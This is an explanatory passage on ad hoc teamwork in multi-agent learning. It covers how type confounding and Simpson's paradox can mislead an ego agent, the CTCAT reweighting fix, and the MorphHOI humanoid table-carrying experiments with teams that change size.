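An ego agent can identify every teammate's type correctly and still respond badly, because individuals of the same type can differ. In Wolfpack, for example, hunters of one type wait for help before approaching prey, but they start waiting at different distances. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* that averaging over such individuals can make the wrong response look best, a problem they call type confounding.

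One of their tests uses medical records of kidney stone patients. The patients stand in for teammates of one type, and the two treatments for the ego agent's possible responses:

| Patients | Recovered after open surgery | Recovered after closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

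Open surgery did better for both sizes of stone, but closed surgery looks better overall because doctors used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the overall comparison more precise but wouldn't correct it.

The correction that Xing and colleagues propose, CTCAT, multiplies each outcome in the training data by a weight:

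w = Pr(response | type) / Pr(response | type, individual)

Half of the patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did, so each open-surgery outcome for small stones is weighted by 0.5/0.24, or about 2.1. For large stones the share was 77%, so the weight is about 0.65. Weighted this way, the recovery rate is 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery, so open surgery does better overall, as it does for each stone size. CTCAT's estimates were 84% and 79%, while standard Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, gave 77% and 83%.

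Xing and colleagues also tested CTCAT in a pursuit game with two predators. The ego agent chose among four ready-made policies, one of which was best for every teammate of the type. When they changed which individuals were common in training, LIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS often chose one of the other policies, whereas CTCAT's choices stayed the same. Watching a teammate for longer helps the ego agent recognise its type, but can't correct a response that was already wrong. With 15 steps of observation instead of five, the share of correct choices rose by only about 10% for most of the other methods, which remained about 40% behind CTCAT.

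CTCAT needs each training record to be labelled with the individual who produced it, and it assumes that nothing else distorts the comparison. It can't correct for a response that the ego agent never tried with some of the individuals. All the tests involved a single partner, and Xing and colleagues leave larger and open teams to future work. In an open team, the number of members could distort the comparison in the same way as the size of the stones. If the ego agent mostly tried one response in large teams and another in small ones, the difference between their average results would partly reflect team size.

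Training can also mislead an ego agent if certain types always appear together, because the agent can't tell which type its response should depend on. GPL's training reduces this risk by drawing each newcomer's type independently of the types already present.

### New members that are not strangers

A system can adjust to a new team size without inferring how its members behave. In *One Policy, Many Bodies* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026), teams of simulated humanoids walk to a table, lift it, carry it to a target and put it down. The bodies differ in height, weight, strength and joints. During training, each team had two to four members and did not change during an episode.

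The MorphHOI system succeeded in 94.5% of episodes with four team members, 87.8% with eight, 80.0% with twelve and 51.0% with sixteen. An earlier system, retrained on the same bodies, succeeded in 88.0% of episodes with four members and 81.7% with eight. When none of the bodies had appeared in training, MorphHOI succeeded in 93.9% of episodes with four members and 80.0% with eight.

Cao and colleagues also changed the team in the middle of two carries. In one, three humanoids were carrying a round table when a fourth appeared five metres away, three seconds into the episode. It walked over and gripped the rim about three seconds later, while the others moved apart to make room, and the four put the table down together. In the other, one of five carriers let go after 6.7 seconds and walked off, and the remaining four moved into new positions and finished the job. None of the humanoids fell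 in either episode. One example of each shows that the policy can handle such a change, but not how often it would succeed.

The newcomer in the first carry was not a stranger in the sense of ad hoc teamwork, because all the humanoids run the same policy and each receives a description of its teammates' bodies, including their proportions, mass and strength. At every step, the policy also computes which part of the rim each member should hold, based on everyone's position and body, and the members agree on this division because they all use the same calculation. The policy's input covers only the last fraction of a second of its teammates' movements, so a newcomer without a record is at no disadvantage.

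The body descriptions helped. When the humanoids weren't given their teammates' descriptions, their average success rate over teams of two, four and eight fell from 93.0% to 89.4%. When each one received a teammate's description in place of its own, the rate fell to 71.2%. But these descriptions cover only what a teammate's body can do. A robot from another manufacturer might grip the table somewhere else or lift it at a different moment, and the others would have to learn this by watching it.
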